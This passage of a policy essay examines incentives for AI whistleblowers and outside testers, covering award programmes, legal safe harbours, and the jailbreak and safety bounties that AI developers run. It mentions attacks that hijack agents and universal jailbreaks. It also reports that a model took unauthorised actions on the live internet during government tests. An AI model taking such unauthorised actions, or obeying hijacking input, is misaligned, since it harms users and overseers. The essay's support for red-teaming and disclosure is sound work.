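Other studies also suggest that awards deter wrongdoing. Nyreröd and Spagnolo cite research that found less tax evasion under an Israeli award programme and less aggressive accounting after the SEC's began. Heemin Lee's *Does the Threat of Whistleblowing Reduce Accounting Fraud?* finds a deterrent effect from state versions of the False Claims Act. In a laboratory experiment by Abbink and Wu, rewards strongly deterred illegal deals between people who met once but had limited effect on people who dealt with each other repeatedly, as colleagues at an AI company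 do. Even a Lawfare article that favours awards for export-control tips calls the SEC programme's effect on violations "understudied".

### False reports and bypassed managers

In Casey and Niblett's model, generous awards attract weak tips, but Dey and colleagues found no sign of this. After the rulings, the Justice Department spent 36.5 percent longer investigating the average case and joined 3.2 percent more cases, and 3 percent more settled. If the extra suits had been baseless, the department should have dismissed them quickly.

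The evidence on settlements is weaker than it looks because one of the rulings strengthened whistleblowers' position in negotiations, so more cases might have settled even if their quality hadn't changed. The longer investigations are stronger evidence. But a lawsuit takes considerable effort, and a lawyer who is paid only for winning will usually refuse a hopeless one, whereas anyone can send the SEC a tip. Two people sent it more than 14,000 tips in fiscal 2024 and about 12,000 in fiscal 2025. The SEC can permanently bar people who file three or more frivolous award claims, and it barred five claimants that year. A programme for AI would probably need a similar rule from the start.

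Companies also worry that employees will go straight to the government for money without giving managers a chance to fix the problem. Dey and colleagues found no fall in the share of whistleblowers who had complained internally before suing. They studied only disputes that ended in court, so they would have missed an employee who once would have settled the matter quietly with a manager. But the employees who did complain internally say in most of their lawsuits that the company ignored the issue, and only 6 percent describe an internal investigation.

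Awards can help a company's own reporting system. The SEC may pay a higher percentage to someone who reported internally first, and managers have more reason to take a complaint seriously if the employee could otherwise take it to the SEC for an award. Poorly drafted legal protection may do more than awards to push employees to report externally. Nyreröd and Spagnolo cite a 2018 Supreme Court ruling that the retaliation protections in the law behind the SEC programme cover only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who tells a manager first has to rely on other laws.

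### Waiting until the case is big enough

Requiring a minimum penalty for an award can give whistleblowers a reason to delay reporting. Suppose a fraud adds $100,000 a month to the eventual sanctions. If a whistleblower reported it after six months, the sanctions would be $600,000 and the SEC would pay no award. After eleven months, the sanctions would be $1.1 million and the award would be between $110,000 and $330,000.

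*Hijacking the Moral Imperative* (Berger, Perreault and Wainberg, 2017) tested how people respond when awards are paid only for frauds above a minimum size. Participants tended to put off reporting a fraud that was still too small to qualify. The result fits the theory that money crowds out moral motives, so that a fraud no longer seems worth reporting without an award.

The SEC tries to discourage waiting by cutting awards for unreasonable delay, as it did eight times in fiscal 2025. A whistleblower who waits also risks a colleague reporting first, which could leave the second report with no original information. Neither deterrent helps much when only one person knows about the fraud and it is still too small to earn an award. Dropping the minimum would remove that reason to wait, but a percentage award would still grow with the penalty. Delay could be much worse in an AI company than in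 an accounting department, because an unsafe model might cause harm before the case became valuable.

The increase in False Claims Act suits suggests that larger awards attract more people than they deter, at least among people prepared to sue. AI safety staff may be different, since Kokotajlo and Coxon both spoke up without the prospect of an award. An award can also make a warning less believable, because the company would point out that its accuser stood to collect millions.

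US antitrust officials similarly feared that rewards would make whistleblowers less credible as witnesses, according to Nyreröd and Spagnolo. The two economists suggest paying the first participant who reports a cartel and having a second, who receives leniency but no money, testify in court. That could work in AI when several people have seen the same test results. A simpler safeguard is to let whistleblowers decline the award or give it away.

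### How large a penalty would cover the loss

The average False Claims Act whistleblower can expect an award that exceeds their lost income, even after paying a lawyer. The income loss that Dey and colleagues found amounts to $5,500 to $6,500 a year, or $55,000 to $65,000 over ten years before discounting future losses. The expected award is about $140,000. If a lawyer takes 40 percent, the whistleblower keeps $84,000.

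As with the losses, though, individual awards may vary widely around the average. If one whistleblower in ten received $1.4 million and the rest received nothing, the average would be $140,000, but most would be worse off for having sued. An award of $140,000 would also be less than the average cost of about £217,000 in Kenny and Fotaki's survey.

For an AI employee with valuable shares, the penalty has to be much larger. The expected award matches the loss when

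$$D = \frac{L}{rq}$$

Here *D* is the penalty collected, *L* is the loss, *r* is the whistleblower's share and *q* is the chance of receiving an award. The table excludes lawyers' fees.

| Loss to cover | Penalty needed at 10 percent | Penalty needed at 30 percent | At 30 percent with a one-in-four chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $65,000, ten years of lost income | $650,000 | $217,000 | $867,000 |
| $1,575,000, the dismissed employee in the earlier example | $15.8 million | $5.3 million | $21 million |
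| $2 million in shares | $20 million | $6.7 million | $26.7 million |

Retaliation isn't certain either. If the employee puts its probability at 60 percent, the expected loss falls by 40 percent, and so does the penalty needed for an award to cover it. Even so, a programme that more than covers a billing clerk's losses may give a senior AI researcher almost no financial reason to speak.

Existing AI law is far from these numbers. California's SB 53, for example, caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation. Thirty percent of that is $300,000, which is more than enough for the clerk but only 15 percent of $2 million. If California copied the SEC's rules unchanged, a whistleblower would earn nothing from a single violation, because the penalty could never exceed the $1 million minimum.

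### Dangers that break no law

Raising the maximum penalty wouldn't help the engineer whose company plans to test a hacking model in a weak environment. If the test is legal, there is no penalty from which to pay a 30 percent award. Even an accurate warning would earn nothing, though the public might gain more from it than from any report of fraud.

The existing programmes can apply to some AI companies in another way. A company that lied to investors about its safety tests might owe the SEC a large penalty, and one that lied about them to win a government contract might face a False Claims Act suit. But in both cases the whistleblower would be rewarded for exposing the lie, so these programmes, like SB 53, would do less for employees at a company that ran the same tests openly.

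An award that depends on a penalty also tends to arrive late, because investigators must first prove a violation and collect the money, which can take years. The people with the most valuable information about a dangerous model may need to speak before its release. If the company responds by canceling a planned test, the warning has worked, but there is no penalty from which to pay an award.

### Fixed payments and a levy

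A government could instead pay a fixed sum for any report that an expert panel judges serious and well founded. The payment could come within months, and it wouldn't grow if the whistleblower waited for more harm. The hard part is deciding which reports deserve it. A court can establish that a hospital sent false bills, but when a company adds a safeguard after a report and nothing goes wrong, nobody can be sure the safeguard prevented any harm.

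The size of the payment also pulls in two directions. Suppose reporting costs an employee $10,000 in time and advice, and the panel pays $200,000. Anyone who sees more than a 5 percent chance of convincing the panel gains by reporting, even before counting conscience. At $50,000 the report has to have more than a 20 percent chance, which would keep out many weak tips but leave a dismissed researcher with a fraction of the loss. (These numbers are invented and ignore retaliation.)

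The panel could separate reward from compensation by making a modest payment for a valid report and repaying documented losses only to people who suffered retaliation. Nobody could then earn the larger sum just by reporting a vague hunch. This would be harder to run, because somebody would have to value the lost shares.

The money could come from a levy on large AI developers. If ten companies, each with $5 billion in annual revenue, paid 0.02 percent of it, the fund would receive $10 million a year. That would cover 200 payments of $50,000, or five losses of $2 million. The levy would be a small expense for these companies, but they would pay the same whether they behaved well or badly, so it wouldn't punish any of them for hiding a danger.

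An award programme also needs secure funding before whistleblowers can rely on it. When Congress created one for reports of money laundering, it left the payments to annual appropriations, provided no money and set no minimum award. Nyreröd and Spagnolo warned that leaving awards to officials' discretion could make the programme much less effective. Congress added a 10 percent minimum and a dedicated fund in 2022.

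| Design | Pays for a lawful danger? | Who pays | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of penalties for breaking AI law | No | The violator | Penalties may be too small |
| Share of fines for chip export violations | No | The violator | Covers only one kind of wrongdoing |
| Fixed payment | Yes | Taxpayers or a levy | Judging a danger that never materialised |
| Repayment of losses from a levy | Yes | Large developers | Proving retaliation and valuing shares |

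Awards for reporting violations of AI law are the easiest to add, because lawmakers could attach them to existing rules and make violators pay for them. They would become more useful if AI law covered more of the real dangers and imposed larger penalties. For now, a fixed payment combined with repayment of losses fits the engineer's problem better, though no large programme has tested it. The EU's whistleblower directive doesn't require member states to offer financial rewards.

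### The bill on smuggled chips

The award proposal that has gone furthest in Congress concerns AI hardware. The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would pay people who report export control violations, including the diversion of advanced AI chips to countries the United States considers adversaries. The *Issue Brief* from IAPS, an AI policy think tank, explains that the bill's sponsors modelled it on the SEC programme and would fund the awards from violators' penalties.

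The Commerce Department would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and would have to open a formal investigation if it was. It would update the whistleblower at least every 90 days. An award would be 10 to 30 percent of the fine collected, so a $10 million fine could pay $1 million to $3 million. Unlike the SEC's rules, the bill sets no minimum fine for an award. People who aren't US citizens could qualify, which matters because much of the evidence of smuggling is likely to be abroad.

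The bill includes safeguards against weak or opportunistic tips. Whistleblowers would have to swear to their information under penalty of perjury, and the department could ban people who repeatedly submitted reports that weren't credible. Some compliance and audit staff would normally have to report the problem internally and wait 120 days before they could earn an award. There would be exceptions if they reasonably believed that the company was obstructing an investigation or that serious financial harm was likely.

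The bill's weak point is that it says the department "may" pay an award, so a whistleblower whose tip led to a large fine could still receive nothing. Suppose a whistleblower expects a $10 million fine, a 10 percent share and a one-in-four chance that the tip succeeds. The expected award is $250,000 if the department pays everyone who qualifies, but $125,000 if it pays only half of them. If an employer retaliates, the bill also gives the whistleblower double back pay and the right to go directly to federal court.

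The Senate passed the bill on 20 May 2026, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, which also lists a House version that a committee sent to the full House in April. whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026) described the Senate bill as pending in the House on 11 June. Like the other federal bills, it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

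## Legal permission and bounties for outside testers

Outside testers have no job at the developer to lose and no shares that the developer could cancel. The whistleblower bills in Congress mostly don't cover them, and awards tied to penalties would seldom help them, because most of the flaws they find break no law. They first need permission to test. Payment for their time is a separate issue, and they often receive none.

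A tester's permission depends on their relationship with the developer. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel distinguish evaluators under contract with a developer from those without a contract. Invited testers get permission and sometimes better access and pay, but the developer chooses them and often makes them sign an NDA. Uninvited testers choose their own questions and can publish what they find, but they may be breaking the developer's rules as soon as they start testing. A public bounty falls between the two because it gives anyone permission to look for certain flaws.

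### From finding a flaw to getting it fixed

Suppose a university researcher with no ties to the developer suspects that a chatbot will give dangerous advice in some situations.

1. The researcher opens an account and pays for it. The developer can close the account at any time.
2. The researcher asks for answers that the chatbot should refuse to give. This usually breaks the terms of service, even if the aim is to get the flaw fixed, and the developer may have grounds to sue.
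3. The researcher repeats the test and writes a report. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so one bad answer proves little. Nobody pays for this work.
4. The researcher decides whom to tell. Other companies' models may have the same flaw.
5. The developer checks the report, and may reject it as a duplicate, as out of scope or as impossible to reproduce. The researcher is usually expected to keep quiet in the meantime.
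6. The developer fixes the flaw, or doesn't, and the researcher publishes. In software security the usual wait is 90 days from the report.

| Cost | Uninvited tester | Invited tester |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Unpaid unless a bounty covers the flaw | Paid by the hour, by prize or not at all |
| Model access | Buys an ordinary account | Often gets free or deeper access |
| Breach of terms | Likely | Unlikely within the agreed tests |
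| Lawsuit or prosecution | Possible | Unlikely within the agreed tests |
| Account suspension | Possible without warning | Less likely, but the developer can end the invitation |
| Secrecy | Until the flaw is fixed, by convention | Often for as long as the NDA lasts |

### The 2024 review of seven developers

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest account of these costs, though it is almost three years old. The researchers reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere, and found that leading companies' terms prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws. To their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Only Google and Inflection gave users any reason when enforcing their rules, and the researchers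 found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended accounts most often. After the artist Reid Southen, who co-wrote the review, showed that the system could reproduce copyrighted images, the company repeatedly suspended his account without warning. Suspensions without refunds soon cost a tester hundreds of dollars, and opening a new account is difficult if the company has blocked the tester's credit card and email address. Losing the account can also disrupt a researcher's other projects that use the same model, which can be a far greater loss than the subscription fee.

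Two American laws create most of the legal risk for outside testers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who accesses its computers without authorisation or goes beyond the access it has granted. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who get around technical measures that protect copyrighted work. Lawyers disagree about how either law applies to someone who only types unusual requests into a chatbot. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI made a related argument, alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

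Most of the lawsuits and threats that Longpre and colleagues cite come from software security and social media research, so an AI tester's chance of a lawsuit is probably low. But even a small chance matters to someone who isn't being paid. If one tester in 500 had to spend $200,000 on a defence, the expected cost would be $400 each. (Both numbers are invented.)

The review also describes testers who adapt by picking safer subjects, such as text instead of images. Others share findings only with close contacts, which protects them but leaves the public uninformed. These observations come from informal conversations among the researchers and their colleagues, who had all chosen to do safety research. The researchers acknowledge that this leaves out anyone the risk had already deterred. They were also campaigning for a change in policy. There is good enough evidence that the suspensions happened,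 but nobody can calculate a disclosure rate from these conversations.

### What a safe harbour can promise

Longpre and colleagues proposed two promises that developers could make to testers who act in good faith. Under a legal safe harbour, the developer agrees not to sue, treats the research as authorised, and waives the terms of service that would forbid it. It also agrees to make the tester's good faith known if somebody else sues. Under a technical safe harbour, the developer makes reasonable efforts not to penalise the tester's account and offers an appeal if it does. Testers need both because a company that promises not to sue can still close their accounts.

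The legal promise makes retaliation less likely only from the company that gives it, and it cannot prevent prosecution. In 2022 the US Justice Department adopted a policy that good-faith security research should not lead to charges, but the policy defines such research as work on a "security flaw or vulnerability". Ilona Cohen, the chief legal officer of HackerOne, a platform companies use to receive reports of flaws, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). In some places, generating certain images is a crime even for a tester who intends to report them, and developers cannot waive that law.

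A company can't make legal promises on behalf of other companies, but its bounty rules can still offer testers some protection. GitHub, which hosts software code, promises not to take legal action over good-faith mistakes or report them to the police. If a flaw affects another company, GitHub shares the details only after that company commits not to sue, and it shares the tester's name only with written permission. An AI developer could do the same when a tester finds that someone else's app built on its model leaks private messages.

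Rules written for security bugs fit harmful model behaviour badly. A security bug lets someone reach data or systems they shouldn't. If a chatbot explains something dangerous to a paying customer, nobody has broken into anything, and the system may be running as its engineers built it. The tester's evidence is also the output that the terms prohibit. A promise that covers only "vulnerabilities" may therefore not protect a tester who shows that the model would help someone poison people, even if it protects one who steals a test password.

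The company's power to decide who qualifies is another weakness. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" to judge whether a tester had acted in good faith. Anthropic's May 2026 policy for its public bounty keeps that wording but adds that the company will generally presume good faith if testers follow its guidelines. Most testers who follow the rules are probably safe, but the promise is weakest for those whose findings embarrass the company, who also need it most. Longpre and colleagues would instead let a court judge good faith afterwards, based on whether the tester had followed published rules.

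In response to an early draft of the 2024 proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although the researchers thought the boundaries were still unclear. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a brief from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

### One report for every affected company

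In 2025, Longpre, Appel and 32 co-authors published a broader proposal, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which dealt with the work of reporting as well as the legal risk. Longpre and Appel write that many researchers don't report the flaws they find, or tell only one of the developers affected, but they give no figures for either. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) quotes Longpre's complaint that testers mostly either email the developer and never hear what happened, or shame the developer on social media.

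The proposal would first give testers a standard form to record the system and the time of the test, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policy it violates. For harmful outputs, the tester would also report how often they occur. The form would go to a new Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass it to everyone who might need to act, such as developers, companies that build apps on the model, and government agencies. The public would learn of the flaw after a delay.

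The centre would matter most for flaws that several companies' models share. In the rules of a disclosure programme it has since closed, Anthropic (2026) asked anyone who found a flaw affecting several AI services to report it separately to each. Suppose, for illustration, that a report takes five hours to prepare and another two to adapt and follow up with each company. Reporting to six companies would take 17 hours, or seven if one form and one follow-up were enough. The tester would still be unpaid, but the certain cost *c* would fall by more than half.

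The centre would also create a risk of leaks, because more people would know about each flaw before it was fixed. Longpre and Appel want the centre to set the period of secrecy and handle requests to extend it, which would spare testers from negotiating alone with a company that keeps asking for more time. In April 2025 the team was building a prototype website for the reports and discussing a pilot of the centre with possible partners.

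### HackerOne's AI safe harbour

HackerOne (2026) launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, not to take legal action, to grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and to support the tester if a third party brings a claim. The safe harbor covers only AI systems the company owns or controls. The announcement does not list protection from account suspension among these commitments.

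The new text improves on many companies' own promises in two ways. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guide for its customers, advises that a company shouldn't decide on its own whether research was in good faith, and that it can't withdraw the protection retroactively. The guide also says that adopting the safe harbour doesn't change a programme's scope. A company can therefore display the badge and still leave its most important model off its list of systems to test.

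It isn't clear that any leading AI developer has adopted the AI safe harbour. HackerOne's launch announcement names Anthropic as a customer but lists no adopters. HackerOne's record of Anthropic's bounty policy from 7 May 2026 has blank fields for both the AI safe harbour and the platform's older safe harbour for security research, although Anthropic had adopted the older one for its previous disclosure programme. Anthropic has opened another programme since, so its position may have changed. OpenAI runs its bounties on a rival platform, Bugcrowd, so it could copy HackerOne's wording but wouldn't get HackerOne's badge.

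Adoption may be slow even if companies have no objection. HackerOne now enables the older safe harbour by default for new programmes, but companies have to switch on the AI version themselves. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) found that 171 of the 590 programmes visible to pwnkit's account (29 percent) had adopted the older version, which HackerOne introduced in 2022 and calls widely adopted. The count was made by a company that sells an automated testing tool and covers software security, but it suggests that most programmes can go for years without adopting a voluntary safe harbour.

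### OpenAI's safety bounties

A safe harbour removes a risk for testers but doesn't pay them for results, as a bounty does. OpenAI (2026) launched its public Safety Bug Bounty in March for flaws that could cause harm but aren't conventional security bugs. It covers attacks that hijack an AI agent to leak a user's data or do something harmful, leaks of OpenAI's own confidential information, and ways of evading account restrictions. It excludes jailbreaks, which get a model to give answers its safeguards should block. OpenAI may still pay for other flaws that lead directly to user harm if the report includes specific steps to fix them.

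An attack that hijacks someone else's agent must work at least half the time to qualify for OpenAI's bounty. The rule saves OpenAI from investigating flukes, but it also excludes some serious flaws. An attack that worked 5 percent of the time would still hijack about 500 agents if someone aimed it at 10,000. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the threshold far too high, and this example supports that view. OpenAI could instead ask for a reliable estimate of the success rate and pay more for attacks that succeed more often.

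The rewards have been small. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives a maximum of $7,500. In the programme's first days, DIGIT found two rewarded reports on Bugcrowd, averaging $500. The forum post later gave the total as six, with a recent average of $250, the minimum. OpenAI's older security bounty had rewarded 417 reports by the spring, with a recent average of about $591.

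Six rewards could mean that OpenAI's products have few such flaws, which is the most likely explanation according to the post. The low number could also mean that few people are looking or that OpenAI interprets the rules narrowly. Outsiders can't tell, because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it rejected or why. Publishing a few anonymised rejections would take little effort and save later testers from working on flaws that OpenAI won't pay for.

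OpenAI pays for some jailbreaks privately. In April 2026 it offered $25,000 for the first "universal" jailbreak of GPT-5.5 that worked on all five of the company's questions about biological risks. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and raised the reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign an NDA. The April NDA covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*.

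There is good reason to keep a working method secret, since it could help someone make a weapon. But an NDA that also covers communications could stop a tester from telling the public that OpenAI rejected a valid report or left a flaw unfixed for months. A narrower agreement could keep the method secret but let the tester disclose, after a fixed period, that a flaw existed and how the company handled it.

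### Anthropic's programmes

Anthropic also separates bugs from model behaviour. Its public bounty on HackerOne pays for flaws in its infrastructure and code. Jailbreaks, harmful content and false answers are out of scope, but testers can report them to a separate email address. The policy mentions no payment for those reports.

Testers may be paid nothing for a good report, even one within scope. Anthropic pays only the first person to report a flaw, and pays one bounty for several flaws with the same cause. In May it said it still welcomed reports about one kind of flaw in Claude Code, its programming tool, but would probably close new ones as duplicates because it was already working on a broad fix. Testers can't see what a company already knows, so two people may do equally good work and only one of them may be paid. Anthropic pays $100, at its discretion, for reports that lead it only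 to update its documentation about a risk.

The public policy also asks testers not to tell anyone about a vulnerability until they have written confirmation from Anthropic. The company says it supports researchers' right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. It promises to acknowledge a report within three business days, but sets no date after which a tester may publish without its agreement. A 90-day limit would preserve most of the coordination and prevent indefinite delay.

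Like OpenAI, Anthropic pays for jailbreaks through a more selective programme. The forum post describes one with rewards of up to $35,000, open by invitation or application to people with relevant experience who sign an NDA. The top reward was $15,000 in 2024 and $25,000 in 2025. According to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, the company began the 2025 round with people from the previous year's programme. This is efficient for the company but makes it harder for newcomers to get the experience it asks for.

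| Programme in 2026 | Who can take part | What it mainly pays for | Top payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | The public | Hijacked agents, leaked data, evasion of account limits | $7,500 |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Accepted applicants under an NDA | Universal jailbreaks about biology | $50,000 |
| Anthropic's private programme | Accepted or invited testers under an NDA | Universal jailbreaks about biology | $35,000 |
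| Google's AI bounty | The public | Harmful actions, leaked data, stolen models | $20,000 |

Developers have strong commercial reasons to hear about jailbreaks before anyone else. In June 2026, a report by Amazon researchers about a jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable 5 led the US government to impose export controls, and Anthropic had to suspend that model and Mythos 5 worldwide. The government lifted the controls after 19 days. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic then opened a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks of Fable 5 that could help with cyberattacks. Anthropic also worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

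If companies adopt the scale, testers can cite it when a developer dismisses a finding as minor. The episode is less useful for judging the risks that ordinary testers face. Amazon has lawyers and sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service, so Anthropic could hardly have treated Amazon's researchers as it might treat an unknown student.

### What a bounty pays per hour

A tester's expected hourly pay is

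$$w = \frac{qP}{h}$$

where *P* is the prize, *q* is the chance that the company accepts the report and pays, and *h* is the number of hours the work takes. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Small public bounty | Large private prize |
|---|---|---|
| Prize | $500 | $50,000 |
| Chance of payment | 20 percent | 1 percent |
| Hours of work | 10 | 40 |
| Expected pay per hour | $10 | $12.50 |

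A tester who could earn $60 an hour elsewhere would need a 4.8 percent chance of winning the large prize to do as well. The small bounty could not match that wage even if acceptance were certain, because it pays $500 for ten hours of work that would earn $600 elsewhere.

Testers bear nearly all the cost of failed attempts. If 100 people each spend 40 hours trying for the large prize, the company can expect to pay one of them $50,000 and gets 4,000 hours of testing. At $60 an hour, that work would cost $240,000, so the testers in effect contribute the other $190,000. The 99 failed attempts are still useful to the company because they are evidence that the safeguard is hard to break.

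Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a week-long public challenge in February 2025 in which 339 people spent a total of about 3,700 hours trying to get past a safeguard. Anthropic paid $55,000 to four winners, one of them a team. That averages about $15 an hour across all participants, although more than 300 of them were paid nothing. By comparison, the median Anthropic engineer's self-reported pay works out to nearly $280 an hour over a 2,000-hour year.

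In an earlier round, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months looking for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for finding one, but nobody did.

It would be unfair to say that Anthropic exploited these people, many of whom presumably enjoyed the puzzle or wanted the recognition. The public challenge began without a prize, and Anthropic announced prizes two days later. It then paid $25,000 more than the $30,000 it had promised, because it rewarded two people who had not met the prize terms. But people with rent to pay can't count on that kind of generosity, so bounties like these will tend to select people who can afford to work for nothing.

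A larger prize may not increase what testers can expect to earn. If the company pays only the first person to succeed and the entrants are equally skilled, doubling the prize doesn't change each person's expected payment if the number of entrants also doubles, though the company gets more testing. Paying for documented hours, or paying a small fee for any competent report, would shift some of the cost of unsuccessful testing to the company. Paying by the hour would also encourage some testers to overstate their hours, so it would probably have to start with testers whose work the company already knew.

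### Do bounties and legal promises bring more reports?

The best evidence on bounty size comes from software security. In *Hacking for Good* (2021), Sridhar and Ng analysed HackerOne's data and estimated that valid reports have a price elasticity of about 0.1 to 0.2. At that rate, doubling the reward would bring in only 7 to 15 percent more valid reports. They concluded that money is not the main motive for most people who send them.

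That estimate compares different rewards among programmes that already pay, so it can't show what happens when a company starts paying for something it used to exclude, such as jailbreaks. Those programmes also differ from the current $50,000 prizes in AI, which might attract professionals who would ignore $250. When OpenAI doubled its biology prize, it also changed the model and made the programme permanent, so a rise in reports couldn't be attributed to the larger prize alone.

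The evidence for legal assurances is weaker still. In a 2016 survey for the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, 60 percent of security researchers cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a company to disclose a flaw. The survey recorded intentions rather than behaviour, and it doesn't show how many researchers a safe harbour would reassure.

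Fear of suspension may influence which AI models testers choose, but the evidence is weak. Longpre and colleagues observed that most independent testing in 2024 concentrated on Meta's Llama models and on OpenAI's. Testers could run Llama on their own computers, without an account that could be suspended, and OpenAI often enforced its rules laxly. But those models were also popular, capable and easy to obtain, so testers would probably have made similar choices without any fear of suspension.

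More reports can also overwhelm the people who read them, as in Casey and Niblett's model of whistleblower awards. AI tools have made it easy to write a plausible report about a flaw that doesn't exist. The maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source tool, decided to close their bounty because of such reports. HackerOne now punishes misuse of AI in submissions with a final warning, then a year's suspension, then a permanent ban, according to pwnkit. Penalties like these may keep honest testers' reports from being overlooked, but they also add a risk for an honest tester who fails to notice a false detail in an AI tool's output.

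### Professional evaluators

Some outside testers do this work for a living, and their main difficulty is funding. A developer can hire them directly. OpenAI commissions work at its discretion from members of its network of testers, some of whom get only five or ten hours a year. That is better than hoping for a prize, but it isn't enough to live on. Governments can also pay, as Britain does for its AI Security Institute. Charitable donors support others, including METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

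METR has said that it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Refusing fees removes a conflict of interest. An evaluator whose salaries depend on a developer's next contract has an incentive to play down serious problems, so readers have reason to doubt a favourable result even if the evaluator was honest. Longpre and colleagues point out that auditing research has long recognised this conflict when the audited company selects its own auditor.

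An evaluator who refuses the money still needs access to the developer's models. As an example with invented numbers, suppose an evaluator runs four projects a year on one developer's unreleased models, and a harsh report carries a one-in-five chance of losing that access for two years. The expected loss from publishing is 1.6 projects. This risk matters even if the developer threatens no one, because it can answer the next access request slowly, and the evaluator will never know whether the report was the reason.

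Longpre and colleagues found something similar among academics, who had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped them get into its access programmes, while applicants without connections might never hear back. The review attributes some of this to understaffing, and impressions are weak evidence of favouritism. But researchers who believe that good relations bring access have a reason to avoid criticism, even if the belief is false.

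Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities, nonprofits or a public research body, rather than the developer, could approve testers and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. The developer would still choose which organisations approve testers and could exclude those most critical of it, so the researchers want the public body to help choose them. A developer might reasonably object to giving strangers access to models that can help with cyberattacks. That objection is much stronger for unreleased models than for those that anyone can already use.

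An outside evaluator also needs employees who will explain the company's records, and the disputed dismissals at OpenAI may make such employees harder to find.

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute publicly reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests. The same month, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that incident and three others it had disclosed itself, and said it planned to work with METR on an independent review. The institute, which taxpayers fund, had published an uncomfortable finding about a company whose models it tests, whereas METR's review depended on an invitation from the company under review.

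## Published grants and the people named in them

METR and many smaller safety projects depend on grants, and most funders in the field publish the grants they make. An entry usually gives the recipient's name, the amount and the purpose, and some funders add their reasons, including their doubts. Whistleblowers and outside testers disclose information about a company, whereas funders disclose information about their grantees and usually decide how much of it to publish.

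### The rules at five funders

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which closed in 2026, specialised in small, early grants, many to individuals. EA Funds, which ran it, counts more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million and averaging about $42,000. The fund originally required public reports. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Asya Bergal, who became the fund's chair in February 2021, describes pushing to end that requirement.

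After the change, EA Funds told individuals and new organisations that declining a report would very rarely affect their chances, and promised to contact anyone whose chances it would substantially affect. Established organisations' chances might fall slightly. If managers were uncomfortable making a grant privately with donors' money, they could ask to pass the application to private donors.

LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, seems stricter. An LTFF grantee could decline a report without showing that the work was sensitive. The new fund lists grants publicly unless it concludes, together with the grantee, that the work should stay private, and it counts private grants in its aggregate reports. Its launch announcement also doesn't repeat the assurance about the odds.

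Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, publishes the vast majority of its grants. *Our Process for Publishing Grants* describes rare exceptions for cases where publication could put grantees or their privacy at risk, or make their work much less effective. The organization stopped writing a summary page for most grants in mid-2025, so it now publishes less about a typical grantee, and critics have less information to check.

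The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds for the investor Jaan Tallinn and expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026. It asks applicants how much they are willing to disclose. It won't fund an individual without a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and administers the money on their behalf.

SFF's evaluators can also stay anonymous, and three of the twelve did in 2025, according to the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). An evaluator may want to avoid pressure from disappointed applicants, but anonymity prevents outsiders from checking whether that evaluator works with a recipient.

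Manifund is an online platform where donors fund projects directly or through experts called regrantors. It publishes more than other funders do, including its proposals, evaluations, finances and even meeting notes. When it launched regranting, it advised people with sensitive projects to try other funders, such as the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF).

The UK AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, which awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* requires a named applicant acting for an eligible organisation. The institute may match an independent researcher with a host organisation, which signs the agreement and receives the money.

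| Funder | Can a grantee stay out of public view? | Who decides on the grant | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF (closed) | Yes, on request | Fund managers | Very rare for individuals, perhaps slight for established organisations |
| Coefficient Giving | Rarely, mainly for safety, privacy or effectiveness | Its own staff | Not stated |
| SFF | It asks for applicants' preferences | Tallinn, advised by evaluators | Not stated |
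| Manifund | No | Donors and regrantors | Private projects have to go elsewhere |
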